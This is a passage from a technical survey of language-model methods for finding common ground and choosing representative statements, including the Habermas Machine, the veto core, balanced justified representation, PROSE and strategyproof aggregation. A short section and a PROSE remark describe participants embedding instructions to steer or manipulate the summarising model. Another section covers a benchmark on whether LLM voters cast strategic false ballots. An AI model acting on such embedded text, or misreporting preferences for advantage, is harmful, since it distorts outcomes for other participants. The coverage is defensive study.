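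| Method | Worst-case perplexity | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 35% |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 24% |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 | 16% |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt with prompts | 9.67 | 10% |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 | 6% |

The comparison strongly favours the methods at the top because Llama 3.1 8B proposed the tokens, represented the people and calculated the final scores. Beam search and lookahead used those people's probabilities to choose each token, and the best-of-four method picked the draft with the lowest worst-case perplexity. The Habermas Machine chose its statements by predicted and actual rankings instead. The original version was at a further disadvantage because Chinchilla wrote its statements, and Llama probably assigns lower probabilities to another model's phrasing. The test shows that the searches are good at finding text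 with a low perplexity, but not that people would prefer that text, especially since these probabilities are only weakly related to people's ratings.

Favoring low perplexity can also reward generic wording. A single run, which can only illustrate the problem, used opinions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county. Beam search scored 3.29 and the rebuilt Habermas Machine 14.08. The beam search statement called for better infrastructure and an inclusive community, while the Habermas Machine's statement mentioned traffic cameras, arts education, tenants' rights and support for refugees. Specific proposals are harder to predict, but a resident who had asked for one might well prefer a statement that names it.

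In a further test, Blair and Larson reduced the overlap between the methods and the measures used to evaluate them. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five questions, and Gemma and Llama each calculated perplexities. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods on behalf of each person. The last column gives the average of each method's worst rank across people.

| Method | Perplexity by Gemma | Perplexity by Llama | Worst rank by GPT-4.1 |
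|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Rebuilt Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Writing 50 drafts and keeping the best one ranked first on all three measures. Beam search ranked second when Gemma judged its own statements, but fifth when Llama judged them. The Habermas Machine had more than twice the perplexity of beam search when calculated with Gemma, but GPT-4.1 ranked the two almost equally. A designer choosing between these methods has good reason to start by writing many complete drafts and keeping the best, which is also simpler. However, GPT-4.1's rankings are predictions too, and no participants judged the statements.

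Blair and Larson acknowledge that neither search has a fairness guarantee. Even a perfect search couldn't always find a statement that passes the test they use for lotteries. In the example with A and B, B's supporter can block A, and A's supporters can block B, so no single statement is in the core.

### Giving minorities a veto

A weaker guarantee is possible for a single statement. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose that a minority should be able to rule out the statements it likes least, in proportion to its size. If 30% of the people all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a given one, that one can't win. The statements that no group can rule out this way form the proportional veto core.

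The Schulze method gives no such protection. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority, and 51 of 100 people prefer the insulting draft to every neutral one. The insulting draft beats each of the others by 51 to 49 and wins. Under the veto rule, two of the remaining 49 people could block it. As 2% of the group, they need to prefer more than 98% of the drafts to the insulting one, and they prefer 99%.

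Since nobody can list every possible text, Chooi and colleagues measure the share of drafts by how often the language model would produce them. They also allow a small margin ε, so a group with a share t of the people can block a statement only if it prefers more than a share 1 − t + ε of the drafts to that statement. Statements that no group can block always make up at least a share ε of what the model would write. With ε = 0.1, a batch of 16 drafts therefore has at least an 81% chance of containing one, and a batch of 30 has at least a 95% chance.

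Finding out which draft passes is harder. The proposed method draws many drafts, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes that person's least favourite remaining draft until one is left. To guarantee a result within ε = 0.1 with 95% certainty, the method needs about 10,800 drafts, whatever the size of the population. Chooi and colleagues prove that any method needs a number of drafts that grows with 1/ε². People can't compare thousands of drafts, so a model would have to predict their choices, and the guarantee would depend on those predictions.

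Far fewer drafts were enough in simulations. For each of six political topics, GPT-5-mini wrote statements for 100 invented people and ranked all the statements on each person's behalf. Each voting rule was applied to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. Chooi and colleagues then calculated the smallest ε at which the winner would pass the test for all 100 people. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for a veto rule, 0.011 for the Schulze method, 0.061 for a statement chosen at random and 0.087 for the rule that counts only first choices. The veto rule had an advantage because it is designed to achieve what the test measures. The Schulze method's score was still low, so the kind of majority rule in the example with the insult may be rare in practice. A designer who wants to prevent it can replace the Schulze method with a veto rule and leave the rest of the Habermas Machine as it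 is.

However, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* that the veto core can consist of a single option that nobody approves of, even when almost everyone approves of almost all the others. Suppose five people consider six drafts. Each person disapproves of a different one of the first five drafts and ranks it last. All five also disapprove of the sixth draft and rank it second to last. Four people approve of each of the first five drafts, but the fifth person can veto it alone, because one person in five can veto a draft if they prefer more than four-fifths of the drafts to it, and this person prefers five-sixths. The sixth draft wins because no group can veto it.

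Dong and colleagues propose a version in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option, and an option also needs majority approval to pass. This excludes the sixth draft. If no draft has majority approval, the group has to write new ones.

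## Choosing a few statements to represent a population

A single statement for a whole population has to leave out disagreements or hide them in vague wording. A slate of statements can express several views separately, but it has to give each view its due share of the space. On consultation platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the platform picks a representative few. Boehmer and colleagues note that Polis has informed national policy in Taiwan and Australia and that the United Nations has used Remesh in peacebuilding. But these platforms can only choose from what participants wrote, and nobody may have written the statement that best expresses what a group has in common.

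Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and five other researchers developed generative social choice to get around this limit. A language model writes the statements, so every possible statement is a candidate. The researchers first proved that their procedure is fair if the model answers certain requests, called queries, perfectly. They then tested how well a real model answers these queries.

The procedure uses two kinds of query:

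- A **discriminative query** takes a person and a statement, and returns the rating that the person would give the statement.
- A **generative query** takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. With r = 20, it looks for the statement that at least 20 members like as much as possible, judged by the least keen of the 20.

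### Balanced justified representation

The team's definition of fairness is called balanced justified representation, or BJR. Suppose n people share a slate of k statements. The slate satisfies BJR if one can assign each person to a statement on it so that two conditions hold:

1. Every statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down.
2. There is no group of at least n/k people, no statement α (on the slate or off it) and no rating θ such that every member of the group rates α at θ or higher but rates their assigned statement below θ.

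Suppose ten people need a slate of two statements about their high street, and only three statements are possible. Ratings run from 0 to 4.

| Statement | People 1–6 | People 7–10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: Ban cars | 4 | 0 |
| B: Allow cars | 0 | 4 |
| C: Ban cars at weekends | 2 | 2 |

Each statement on the slate represents five people. The slate of B and C fails because, under any assignment, everyone in the first group gets a statement they rate 2 or lower, while all six rate A at 4. The slate of A and B passes. If people 1 to 5 are assigned to A and the rest to B, only person 6 is dissatisfied, and one person is too few to object.

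A slate that lists A twice also passes, although four of the ten people rate A at 0. With two statements, BJR protects only groups that make up at least half the population. A designer who wants to protect groups of 10% needs at least ten statements.

The common rating θ makes the definition weaker than the core, in which a group can object whenever all its members prefer something else. The team had to weaken it because sometimes no slate would pass the stricter test. Suppose six people share three statements, so any two of them can object. They form two groups of three with nothing in common, and the ratings in each group look like this:

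| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

One of the two groups gets at most one statement of its own. If that statement is α, persons 2 and 3 would both prefer β, and the same problem arises if it is β or γ. Under BJR, however, persons 2 and 3 can't object to α. Their objection would need a θ of 2, because person 2 already has a statement rated 1, but person 3 rates β at only 1.

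BJR also assumes that each person needs one statement that fits them well, whereas some older definitions add up a person's ratings for the whole slate. For example, a slate for two people could contain either one statement for each person, which that person rates at 3 and the other rates at 0, or two bland statements that both people rate at 2. BJR requires the first slate, but those older definitions favour the second because each person's ratings add up to 4 rather than 3.

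### How the procedure builds a slate

The procedure adds one statement at a time:

1. Use a generative query to find the statement with the highest r-th highest rating among the remaining people, where r is n/k rounded up.
2. Add this statement to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k remaining people (up to rounding) who rate it highest. Assign them to it and remove them.
4. Repeat until the slate has k statements.

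In the high street example, r is 5. The fifth-highest rating is 4 for A, 2 for C and 0 for B, so the procedure picks A first, to represent five of the first six people. The sixth person remains, along with people 7 to 10. Among these five people, the fifth-highest rating is the lowest one, which is 0 for A and B but 2 for C, so the procedure adds C. Choosing A and B would have raised the total rating from 30 to 36, but person 6 would have been represented by a statement they rated 0.

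To see why the result always satisfies BJR, suppose that a group of at least n/k people would all rate a statement α at θ or higher. The whole group is still present at the start of the first round that removes any of its members, so α's r-th highest rating is at least θ. The generative query could have returned α in that round, so the statement it did return must also have an r-th highest rating of at least θ. Everyone removed in the round therefore rates their statement at θ or higher. At least one of them belongs to the group, so the group has no valid objection.

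### When the model can't read everyone's answers

The first generative query covers the whole population, but a model can read only a limited amount of text. Suppose ten statements must represent 10,000 people, so any group of 1,000 is large enough to object, and each query can cover only 900 people. Fish's team proved that no procedure can then guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. In their proof, everybody likes one popular statement, and every set of 900 people also has a special statement that only they like. A query about any 900 people can correctly return their special statement, since no other statement would suit them better. But ten special statements please at most 9,000 people. At least 1,000 people are left without a statement they like, and they can object because they all like the popular one.

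Queries that cover 1,000 people are enough in principle, but the obvious method has to try every possible group of that size. The team's lower bound implies that guaranteeing BJR in every case would take more than 10³⁵ queries, even with 1,250 people per query.

Real opinions are unlikely to be so awkward. The team measured their complexity by the largest number d of people such that, for every subset of them, some statement appeals to exactly that subset. If people and statements are points in a three-dimensional space of opinions, and ratings fall with distance, d is 4. The procedure can then query random samples instead of the whole population. The required sample size is proportional to

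k⁴ · ( d + log(k/p) ),

where p is the acceptable probability of failure. The size of the population doesn't appear, so the same sample would do for a city or a country. It isn't small, though. With five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

### Testing the two queries

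For the discriminative query, the team gave GPT-4's base model a person's survey answers, that person's ratings of some example statements with reasons, and a new statement. They predicted the person's rating of the new statement by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. To test this, they asked 100 people to rate six statements from 0 to 4, and predicted each rating from the person's other five. Most of the 600 predictions were within about one point of the true rating.

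The averages leaned towards the middle of the scale. This does no harm if it affects everyone equally, because the procedure uses only the order of the ratings. Errors that differ between people can still change the slate.

The generative query was harder. A single prompt gave results that varied with its wording and the order of the participants. The value of r had little effect on the output, and for large groups the statements were bland, apparently written to appeal to everyone. Blair and Larson contrast this kind of high-level prompting with their own token-by-token method, which they consider easier to verify.

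The team therefore had the model write candidate statements for everyone remaining, for a few people chosen at random, and for clusters of people with similar opinions. Discriminative queries then picked the best candidate. In each of 50 tests, the team drew 40 people and looked for the statement whose 20th-highest rating was highest. The clusters gave the best results of any single source, with scores always above 2.7 out of 4, but they supplied the winning statement in only about a third of the tests, so the other sources were worth keeping. These scores are predictions, because the participants never saw the statements.

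### The pilot on chatbot personalisation

The team tried the whole procedure in November 2023, with a grant from OpenAI. They recruited 100 US residents, balanced by age, gender and race, and asked what rules should govern chatbots that adapt to individual users. Participants considered three scenarios, answered four questions in their own words and rated the six example statements. The procedure then produced five statements, each giving a most important rule with a reason and an example:

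1. Users should control how far the chatbot personalises its answers and what data they supply.
2. Users should always choose whether the chatbot remembers their data.
3. Privacy and data security should come first.
4. The chatbot should not give false or misleading information.
5. The chatbot should protect privacy and collect data only with consent.

A new sample of 100 US residents rated the five statements. The team assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that maximized the total rating. Seventy-five people said that their assigned statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", 18 said "mostly", and 7 said "somewhat" or less. Nobody rated another statement higher than their own, so requiring 20 people per statement did not lower the total rating.

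Because these ratings come from people, they can be used to check BJR without relying on the model's predictions. An objection would need 20 people, and the 75 with a perfect match can't join it. At least 13 of the 20 would have to come from those who already said "mostly", so all 20 would have to rate the same new statement "perfectly". Such a statement may exist, but it would have to be a perfect match for most of the people who don't already have one.

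Four of the five statements are about privacy or user control. To check that the model hadn't invented this emphasis, the team read the first sample's answers and found that 72 of the 100 people raised at least one of these themes. Truthfulness came up in 48 answers.

So much agreement makes the pilot an easy test. GPT-4 wrote the example statements before seeing anyone's answers, yet 49 people in the first sample rated one of them, a call for an opt-out from personalisation, as a perfect match. This suggests that a reasonable statement on this topic could please many people without an elaborate procedure, although the comparison with the final 75 is rough because the two samples had answered different questions beforehand. The team later ran a trial on abortion policy, where agreement is harder to find, and 84 of 100 US residents felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by a slate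 of five statements.

BJR doesn't prevent repetition, which wastes space in a short slate. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, propose an additional condition. They treat two opinions as near-duplicates if almost the same people approve of both. A slate fails if it would still satisfy BJR after one of its opinions was replaced with another that duplicates nothing on the slate. Checking BJR exactly takes too long for large consultations, so they build slates with a faster approximate method. On data from Remesh, this method gave the best compromise between proportionality and diversity for slates of up to about five opinions, though no method was best on every measure. It selects from opinions that people have already written, so it avoids errors in writing new statements but can't create a better one.

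### Allowing for errors and different lengths

The proof of BJR fails if the model's answers are even slightly wrong, so Boehmer and colleagues replace it with a proof that allows for errors. They also set a budget of B words for the whole slate, so the designer doesn't have to choose the number of statements in advance. Each of the n people controls B/n words. With 100 people and a budget of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters and represents 20 people.

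The balanced assignment gives each view a share of the words equal to its share of the population. Suppose nine of ten people hold one view, the tenth holds the opposite view, and stating either takes a tenth of the budget. The balanced definition requires nine-tenths of the words to go to the majority's view. A slate with one statement for each side would give both the same space, yet it would achieve perfect coverage, a common goal that *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes as giving as many people as possible at least one idea they approve of.

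The revised generative query takes a group, a rating and a word limit. Ideally, it returns the statement within the limit that the most members would give at least that rating. Four numbers describe how far the queries may fall short:

- **β:** a predicted rating can be up to β points too high or too low.
- **γ:** the statement returned may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would have.
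- **δ:** those supporters may rate it up to δ points below the requested rating.
- **μ:** the model may find only statements that use up to a fraction μ of the word limit. Boehmer and colleagues added this because GPT-4o often wrote less than it was allowed to.

The new procedure starts at the highest rating and tries every word limit. When a statement has enough predicted supporters for its length, the procedure adds it to the slate and removes those supporters. When no statement qualifies at any length, the procedure lowers the rating by one point and tries again.

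Prediction errors could ruin a simple version of this procedure. The model might write a statement that many people would rate at 5, but the predictor might put all their ratings at 4, so none of them would count as supporters. At the next level, the model might write a statement that people would rate at only 4, the predictor might return 3, and the same failure could repeat at each lower level. The procedure therefore also requests statements for all the higher ratings at every level, so a statement that narrowly missed at 5 can still qualify at 4.

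Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker form of BJR for this procedure. The guarantee covers only groups at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size, and their members' statements may fall short by up to 2β + δ points. The prediction error β counts twice because the predictor can underrate a good statement and overrate the one the procedure picks instead.

Suppose 100 people share 100 words, ratings run from 1 to 6, β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9. With perfect queries, if 20 people would all rate some 20-word statement 6, at least one of them gets a statement they rate 6. With these errors, the group needs 28 people, and the guarantee is only that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 3 or higher. If β rises to 2, the possible shortfall is 5 points, so the guarantee is only a rating of 1 or higher, which any statement would meet.

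No procedure can improve on the 2β + δ, but there may be room to improve the group size. For a slate of five statements, the known lower bound only rules out reducing the factor to 1.11, compared with 1.39 in the example. In simulations with artificial people, where Boehmer and colleagues could control the errors, slates came much closer to exact proportionality than the worst-case bound requires.

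The proofs apply to any model whose errors stay within the limits, but no one has proved limits for an actual model. β is the largest error for any person and any statement the procedure might consider, but the 600 test predictions by Fish's team give only the typical error on six statements. The procedure also searches for statements with high predicted ratings, so it tends to find statements whose predicted ratings are too high.

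γ is harder still to establish. If the model returns a statement with 16 supporters and someone finds another with 20, then γ is at most 0.8. But a failure to find a better statement doesn't show that none exists. In this respect, the veto rule that Chooi and colleagues propose for single statements is safer, because it doesn't require finding the best text imaginable.

### A system that needs only text

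Boehmer and colleagues built PROSE, a system that runs their procedure with GPT-4o. It needs only a word budget and some text from each person, with no example ratings. GPT-4o was poor at finding groups of people who agree, so PROSE first groups similar texts by other means, and GPT-4o then writes a statement for each group.

They tested PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, with 160 words per slate, and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, with 164 words. They compared it with four simpler methods. One writes a statement for each cluster of similar texts. Two use a single prompt, one with people's texts and the other with only the topic. The last is PROSE with exactly five statements of any length, which is closest to the original procedure. The table shows the average rating, from 1 to 6, that GPT-4o predicts people would give their assigned statement.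 The percentages show how many of 100 alternative statements some group could have moved to, in violation of BJR.

| Method | Birth control, balanced ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE, five statements | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
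| One prompt with texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| One prompt, topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE did best in every column. The version with five statements did worse, although its slates were two to three times as long, because five statements were too few to cover the range of opinion. Boehmer and colleagues report statistically significant gains in average rating of 10% to 40%, but their own figures show that two of the 16 comparisons, both on the obesity drug, are not significant at the usual 5% level, and that the smallest gain is about 6%. On that drug, a model given none of the reviews scored within a quarter of a point of PROSE.

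The percentages also show that PROSE didn't achieve exact BJR with the assignments tested, since a single successful objection violates BJR. A better assignment might have removed some of the objections.

Nobody asked the reviewers or residents what they thought of the slates. To avoid favouring PROSE, the evaluation predicted their ratings with a different, more expensive method, in which GPT-4o reasons before it answers. These predictions correlated fairly weakly with those PROSE used. This makes PROSE's lead more convincing, because PROSE wasn't simply maximising the score it was judged by. But both methods try to predict the same opinions, so at least one of them must often be wrong, and β may be too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

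PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes per slate and read 10 to 25 million tokens. That is acceptable for a public consultation that lasts weeks. Boehmer and colleagues say such slates should at most inform decisions, and warn that participants could hide instructions to the model in their comments.

### Slates inside a chatbot's answer

A chatbot meant to reflect a range of opinion on a contested question has only seconds to answer. One proposal is for it to first consult simulated people, each a language model that imitates a real person. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study which simulations to consult. They argue that generative social choice needs too many model calls for this purpose. Their method predicts roughly where each simulated person stands on the question, picks a few who represent the rest, and asks only those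 few.

Their fairness condition entitles each group to a share of the slate in proportion to its size. A group that makes up three-tenths of the population has a claim to three responses on a slate of ten. If every member of that group values the same unselected response at θ or more, at least three responses on the slate must each be worth θ or more to at least one member. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample can approximately represent a far larger population, because the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population's size. The result assumes that people's preferences share a mathematical structure, and it weakens if the simulations imitate people poorly.

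The tests used political questions from Remesh and requests for personal advice from Reddit. At every slate size from three to ten, the method met the condition more often than random selection or standard clustering did. It succeeded less often as the slates grew, probably because larger slates must represent smaller groups and so need more accurate predictions. Consulting every simulation before choosing always worked, but the method is meant to make that unnecessary. The tests measured only how well the chosen responses represented the other simulations, not how well they represented the people being simulated.

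In one test, about 80% of the simulated people agreed that pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethics or politics when they invest. When four responses are chosen, a group must make up a quarter of the population to be entitled to one. The opponents were too few, and the new method chose only supporters. Clustering and random selection both included opponents, which left the supporters with too few responses to meet the condition. A user who wants to know the main arguments on each side might still prefer one of those slates.

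## Testing whether misreporting pays when no money changes hands

The core, the veto core and balanced justified representation concern what people really want, but a procedure uses only what they write, rate or rank. The fairness proofs for these properties therefore assume honest reports. If people lie, the result is fair only to the opinions they stated. The Habermas Machine also relies on honesty when it predicts rankings from written opinions. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) find the same assumption in earlier methods for training a model on feedback from people who disagree.

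A few recent designs provably make honest reporting optimal, or nearly so, without payments, but they give up some welfare or work only for certain kinds of questions.

### How far the impossibility theorem reaches

A rule whose outcome is a text easily meets the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem's requirement of at least three possible outcomes. Gibbard's 1973 result applies even if people submit essays instead of ballots, because it covers any procedure in which people choose what to submit.

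A majority vote between two finished drafts is strategyproof, and a group could use one to choose between the Habermas Machine's initial and revised statements. But honesty would be optimal only in that vote, because the drafts depend on the opinions and critiques people gave earlier.

Lotteries can also remove the incentive to misreport, but they handle compromise badly. Suppose five people each have a favourite statement that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all five value a shared compromise at 0.95, for a total of 4.75. Drawing a person at random and adopting their favourite is strategyproof, but it never picks the compromise and always gives a total of 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like this to prove that any strategyproof way of learning from k people's feedback can produce only 1/k of the welfare of the best outcome.

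Their proof considers only lotteries over dictatorships and rules with two possible outcomes, but other strategyproof lotteries exist. One draws a person and then picks either of that person's two favourites with equal chances, so it would choose the compromise half the time here. The bound still holds, because if such a lottery gave a person's lower choice a better chance than a higher one, that person would gain by swapping the two in their reported ranking. If everyone had 99 private favourites just ahead of the compromise, the compromise would win at most 1% of the time.

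Misreporting can also help a voter when the group ranks the drafts instead of choosing a single winner. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that people prefer whichever ranking disagrees with their own on fewer pairs of options. Under that assumption, with at least five options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats all voters alike and always respects a preference that everyone shares.

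Lederer also calculates the most a voter can gain by lying, measured by the number of pairs of drafts that the resulting ranking puts in the same order as the voter's true ranking. With 16 drafts, as many as the Habermas Machine writes at a time, lying can multiply that number by at least 104 under the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings. If the drafts are instead ordered by the worst rank that any voter gives them, lying can multiply it by at most 14. Factors this large arise only when the result would have matched an honest voter's ranking on almost no pairs.

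### Exaggerated opinions

Restricting the preferences people are assumed to have is often more promising. Suppose a town asks five residents how many days a week it should close the high street to cars. They want 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 days, and each likes a proposal less the further it is from their own number. A model drafts a statement that proposes the average, 2.2 days. The resident who wants 3 days could instead write that the street should close all seven days, which would raise the average to the 3 days that resident wants.

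| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 2.2 | 2 |
| The resident who wants 3 days writes 7 | 3 | 2 |

If the others exaggerate in response, the two residents who want the most closures write 7 and the other three write 0. The statement then proposes 2.8 days, and nobody can gain by changing their answer. Anyone reading the five opinions would also think the town was split between no closures and permanent ones, although everyone wants between one and four days.

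Proposing the median removes the incentive to exaggerate. Here it also minimises the residents' total loss, if each resident's loss is proportional to the distance from their ideal. But most statements vary in more than one way, and a text that takes the median position on every issue may not be coherent or please anyone.

A language model's draft may resemble an average of people's opinions, even though the model doesn't literally compute one. In the Habermas Machine trials, the average weight of minority opinions in the initial statements matched the minorities' share of their groups. If drafts also depend on how strongly people state their views, people should be able to shift a draft by exaggerating.

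The Habermas Machine's vote limits the effect of exaggerating. When preferences lie along a line, the Schulze method picks the median person's favourite draft. A resident who wants 3 days and writes 7 stays on the same side of the median and doesn't move it, so exaggerating can help only by changing which drafts the model writes.

Blair and Larson's lottery also rewards exaggeration. In the earlier example, two people supported statement A, one supported B, and all three valued the compromise C at 0.7, so the lottery always chose C. Suppose one of A's supporters pretends that C is worthless to them. The lottery then picks A 58% of the time, C 28% and B 14%. That person's true expected utility rises from 0.70 to 0.78, while B's supporter's falls from 0.70 to 0.33.

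Such gains are limited in a simpler setting, where a group divides a budget among projects that each person either approves of or doesn't. Lederer cites a result that under the rule that maximises the product of people's utilities, nobody can more than double their utility by lying. A lottery divides probability among statements in the same way, so the limit should also apply when people either accept or reject each statement.

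### Strategic rankings of drafts

People can also write honest opinions and then misreport how they rank the drafts. In the example that introduced the Schulze method, three people preferred A to B to C, two preferred B to C to A, and two preferred C to A to B. Draft A won. If C wins ties, one of the two people who rank A last can change the outcome by falsely ranking C above B. This cuts B's majority over C from 5 votes to 4, the same as C's majority over A, so A and C tie and C wins, giving the person who misreported their second choice instead of their last.

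A similar lie can help a participant in the veto procedure of Chooi and colleagues. Suppose two people use it to choose among three drafts, and each removes one draft, in random order. Person 1 ranks the drafts A, B, C, and person 2 ranks them B, A, C. If both are honest, whoever goes first removes C, and whoever goes second keeps their own favourite and removes the other draft, so A wins half the time. If person 1 falsely ranks B last, A always wins, because person 1 removes B and person 2 removes C in either order.

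Both lies require some idea of how others will vote, which members of a small group may not have. An AI representative, like those in *Habermolt*, might be better at finding chances to benefit from lying. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this, with 600 elections that each have five voters and three to five options. A language model receives its own true preferences, the voting rule and the other four ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to determine whether a lie would get it a better result and which lie is best. Lying helps in exactly half of the elections. Different prompts ask the model to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember that honesty matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

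The June 2026 paper gives only the design and some baselines, with no results from language models. When a false ballot could get the voter a better outcome, a random ballot did so 22% of the time, so a model would have to do clearly better than that to show skill. On average, the best possible ballot produced a winner 1.26 places higher in the voter's ranking, compared with 0.05 for a random ballot.

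Random ballots don't show which rules are easiest to exploit by reasoning. They succeeded least often (13% of the time) under the Borda count, which gives options points for their positions in each ranking, and most often (30%) under instant-runoff voting. But Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which more than 100,000 neural networks learned to manipulate Borda comparatively well and instant-runoff voting comparatively badly when they had limited information.

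### Text written to steer the model

A participant can also submit text meant to influence the summarising model directly, for example by getting it to treat part of an opinion as an instruction. The theorems about voting assume a fixed rule, which this kind of text can change. Even taking the median doesn't protect against this if one person's text affects the positions the model attributes to everyone else.

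*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK to study attacks that try to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. It examines how their success depends on the balance of opinion and the rhetoric they use. The proposed defence screens opinions for attacks, converts them into structured records of people's positions, and trains the model to resist manipulation. Structured records are most useful if the system reads each opinion separately, because one person's text then can't affect how the model reads another's.

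### Measuring what a lie gains

The usual measure of how far a mechanism falls short of strategyproofness is regret, the most that a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Calculating regret requires finding the best possible misreport. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that this search can stop too early when researchers test auctions run by neural networks, which can make an auction look more strategyproof than it is. The search is harder still when a report can be any text. A tester who tries ten exaggerated versions of an opinion and finds no gain can't rule out that another version would produce one.

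A designer could learn a lot about whether exaggeration helps by running the procedure on a group's honest opinions, then again with one member exaggerating theirs, and asking that member which of the resulting statements they prefer. Because drafts vary at random, the designer would have to repeat both versions many times.

Simulated participants would make such trials cheaper, but the results can be misleading. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five language models with people in laboratory auctions. When auction formats were ranked by how far bids strayed from theory, the rankings for three large models without extended reasoning matched the human ranking in important parts. For example, the models' bids strayed further in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, as people's do. But people in second-price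 auctions tend to bid more than the item is worth to them, while most of the models that strayed bid less than it was worth. Simulations might therefore help a designer compare two rules, but they are a poor guide to how much people would lie or in which direction.

People may misreport even when a mechanism is proven strategyproof. Second-price auctions are strategyproof, but in one experiment that Shah and colleagues draw on, only about half of the human bidders in such an auction bid their true value, and about 40% bid more.

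### Learning from feedback with a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues study people who train a model by choosing between pairs of replies. They assume that a person's reward for a reply is a weighted sum of its features, such as brevity and caution. Suppose reply A scores 1/2 on both features, and reply B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on caution. Person 1 cares only about brevity and person 2 only about caution. A standard method picks the reply with the higher total reported reward, which is A, and each person gets 1/2. If person 1 pretends to dislike caution as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4. The method then picks B, so person 1 gets 3/4 and person 2 gets nothing.

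Payments like those Sun and colleagues propose for groups sharing a trained model would prevent this without loss of welfare. In the example, VCG would charge person 1 the 1/2 that person 2 loses because of the lie, leaving person 1 with 1/4, compared with 1/2 for honesty. But a group drafting a public statement may not want to give more influence to people who can afford to pay for it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method works without money:

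1. Estimate each person's weights from their n comparisons, with a range of uncertainty.
2. For each feature, take the median of the weights across people.
3. Choose the way of answering that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

If the estimates were exact, this would be a majority vote on each feature. When most people like caution, the model becomes as cautious as possible, so someone who likes it gains nothing by claiming to like it more. With limited data, the most a person can gain by misreporting is a constant times κ·√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and κ is larger when the comparisons poorly cover the possible ways of answering. Quadrupling n halves this limit.

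The proof also assumes that the model can adjust each feature of the text independently. This is often impossible, since a very short statement can hardly mention everyone's concerns.

The welfare loss has two parts. One is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as more people take part. The other is proportional to k·√(d/n), so a larger group also needs many more comparisons from each member. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the loss vanishes with enough people and data, but their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average as the group grows. This fails when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of people slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% like it much more, with a weight of 0.5. Welfare is highest with as much of the feature as possible, because the average weight is 0.14, but the rule follows the median of −0.1 and supplies as little as possible,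 however many people take part.

### Weighting people by their accuracy

A platform can reward honesty directly if it later learns the right answer. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider workers who judge which of two replies is correct, for example about traffic. Each worker reports a probability, and the platform trains its model on the weighted average. It later checks the answer against road sensors and adjusts the workers' weights.

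A careless way of setting weights encourages exaggeration. In one example, the truth is either 0 or 1. A worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for a report that is further off but within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the truth is 1 with probability 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting 0.6 and 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

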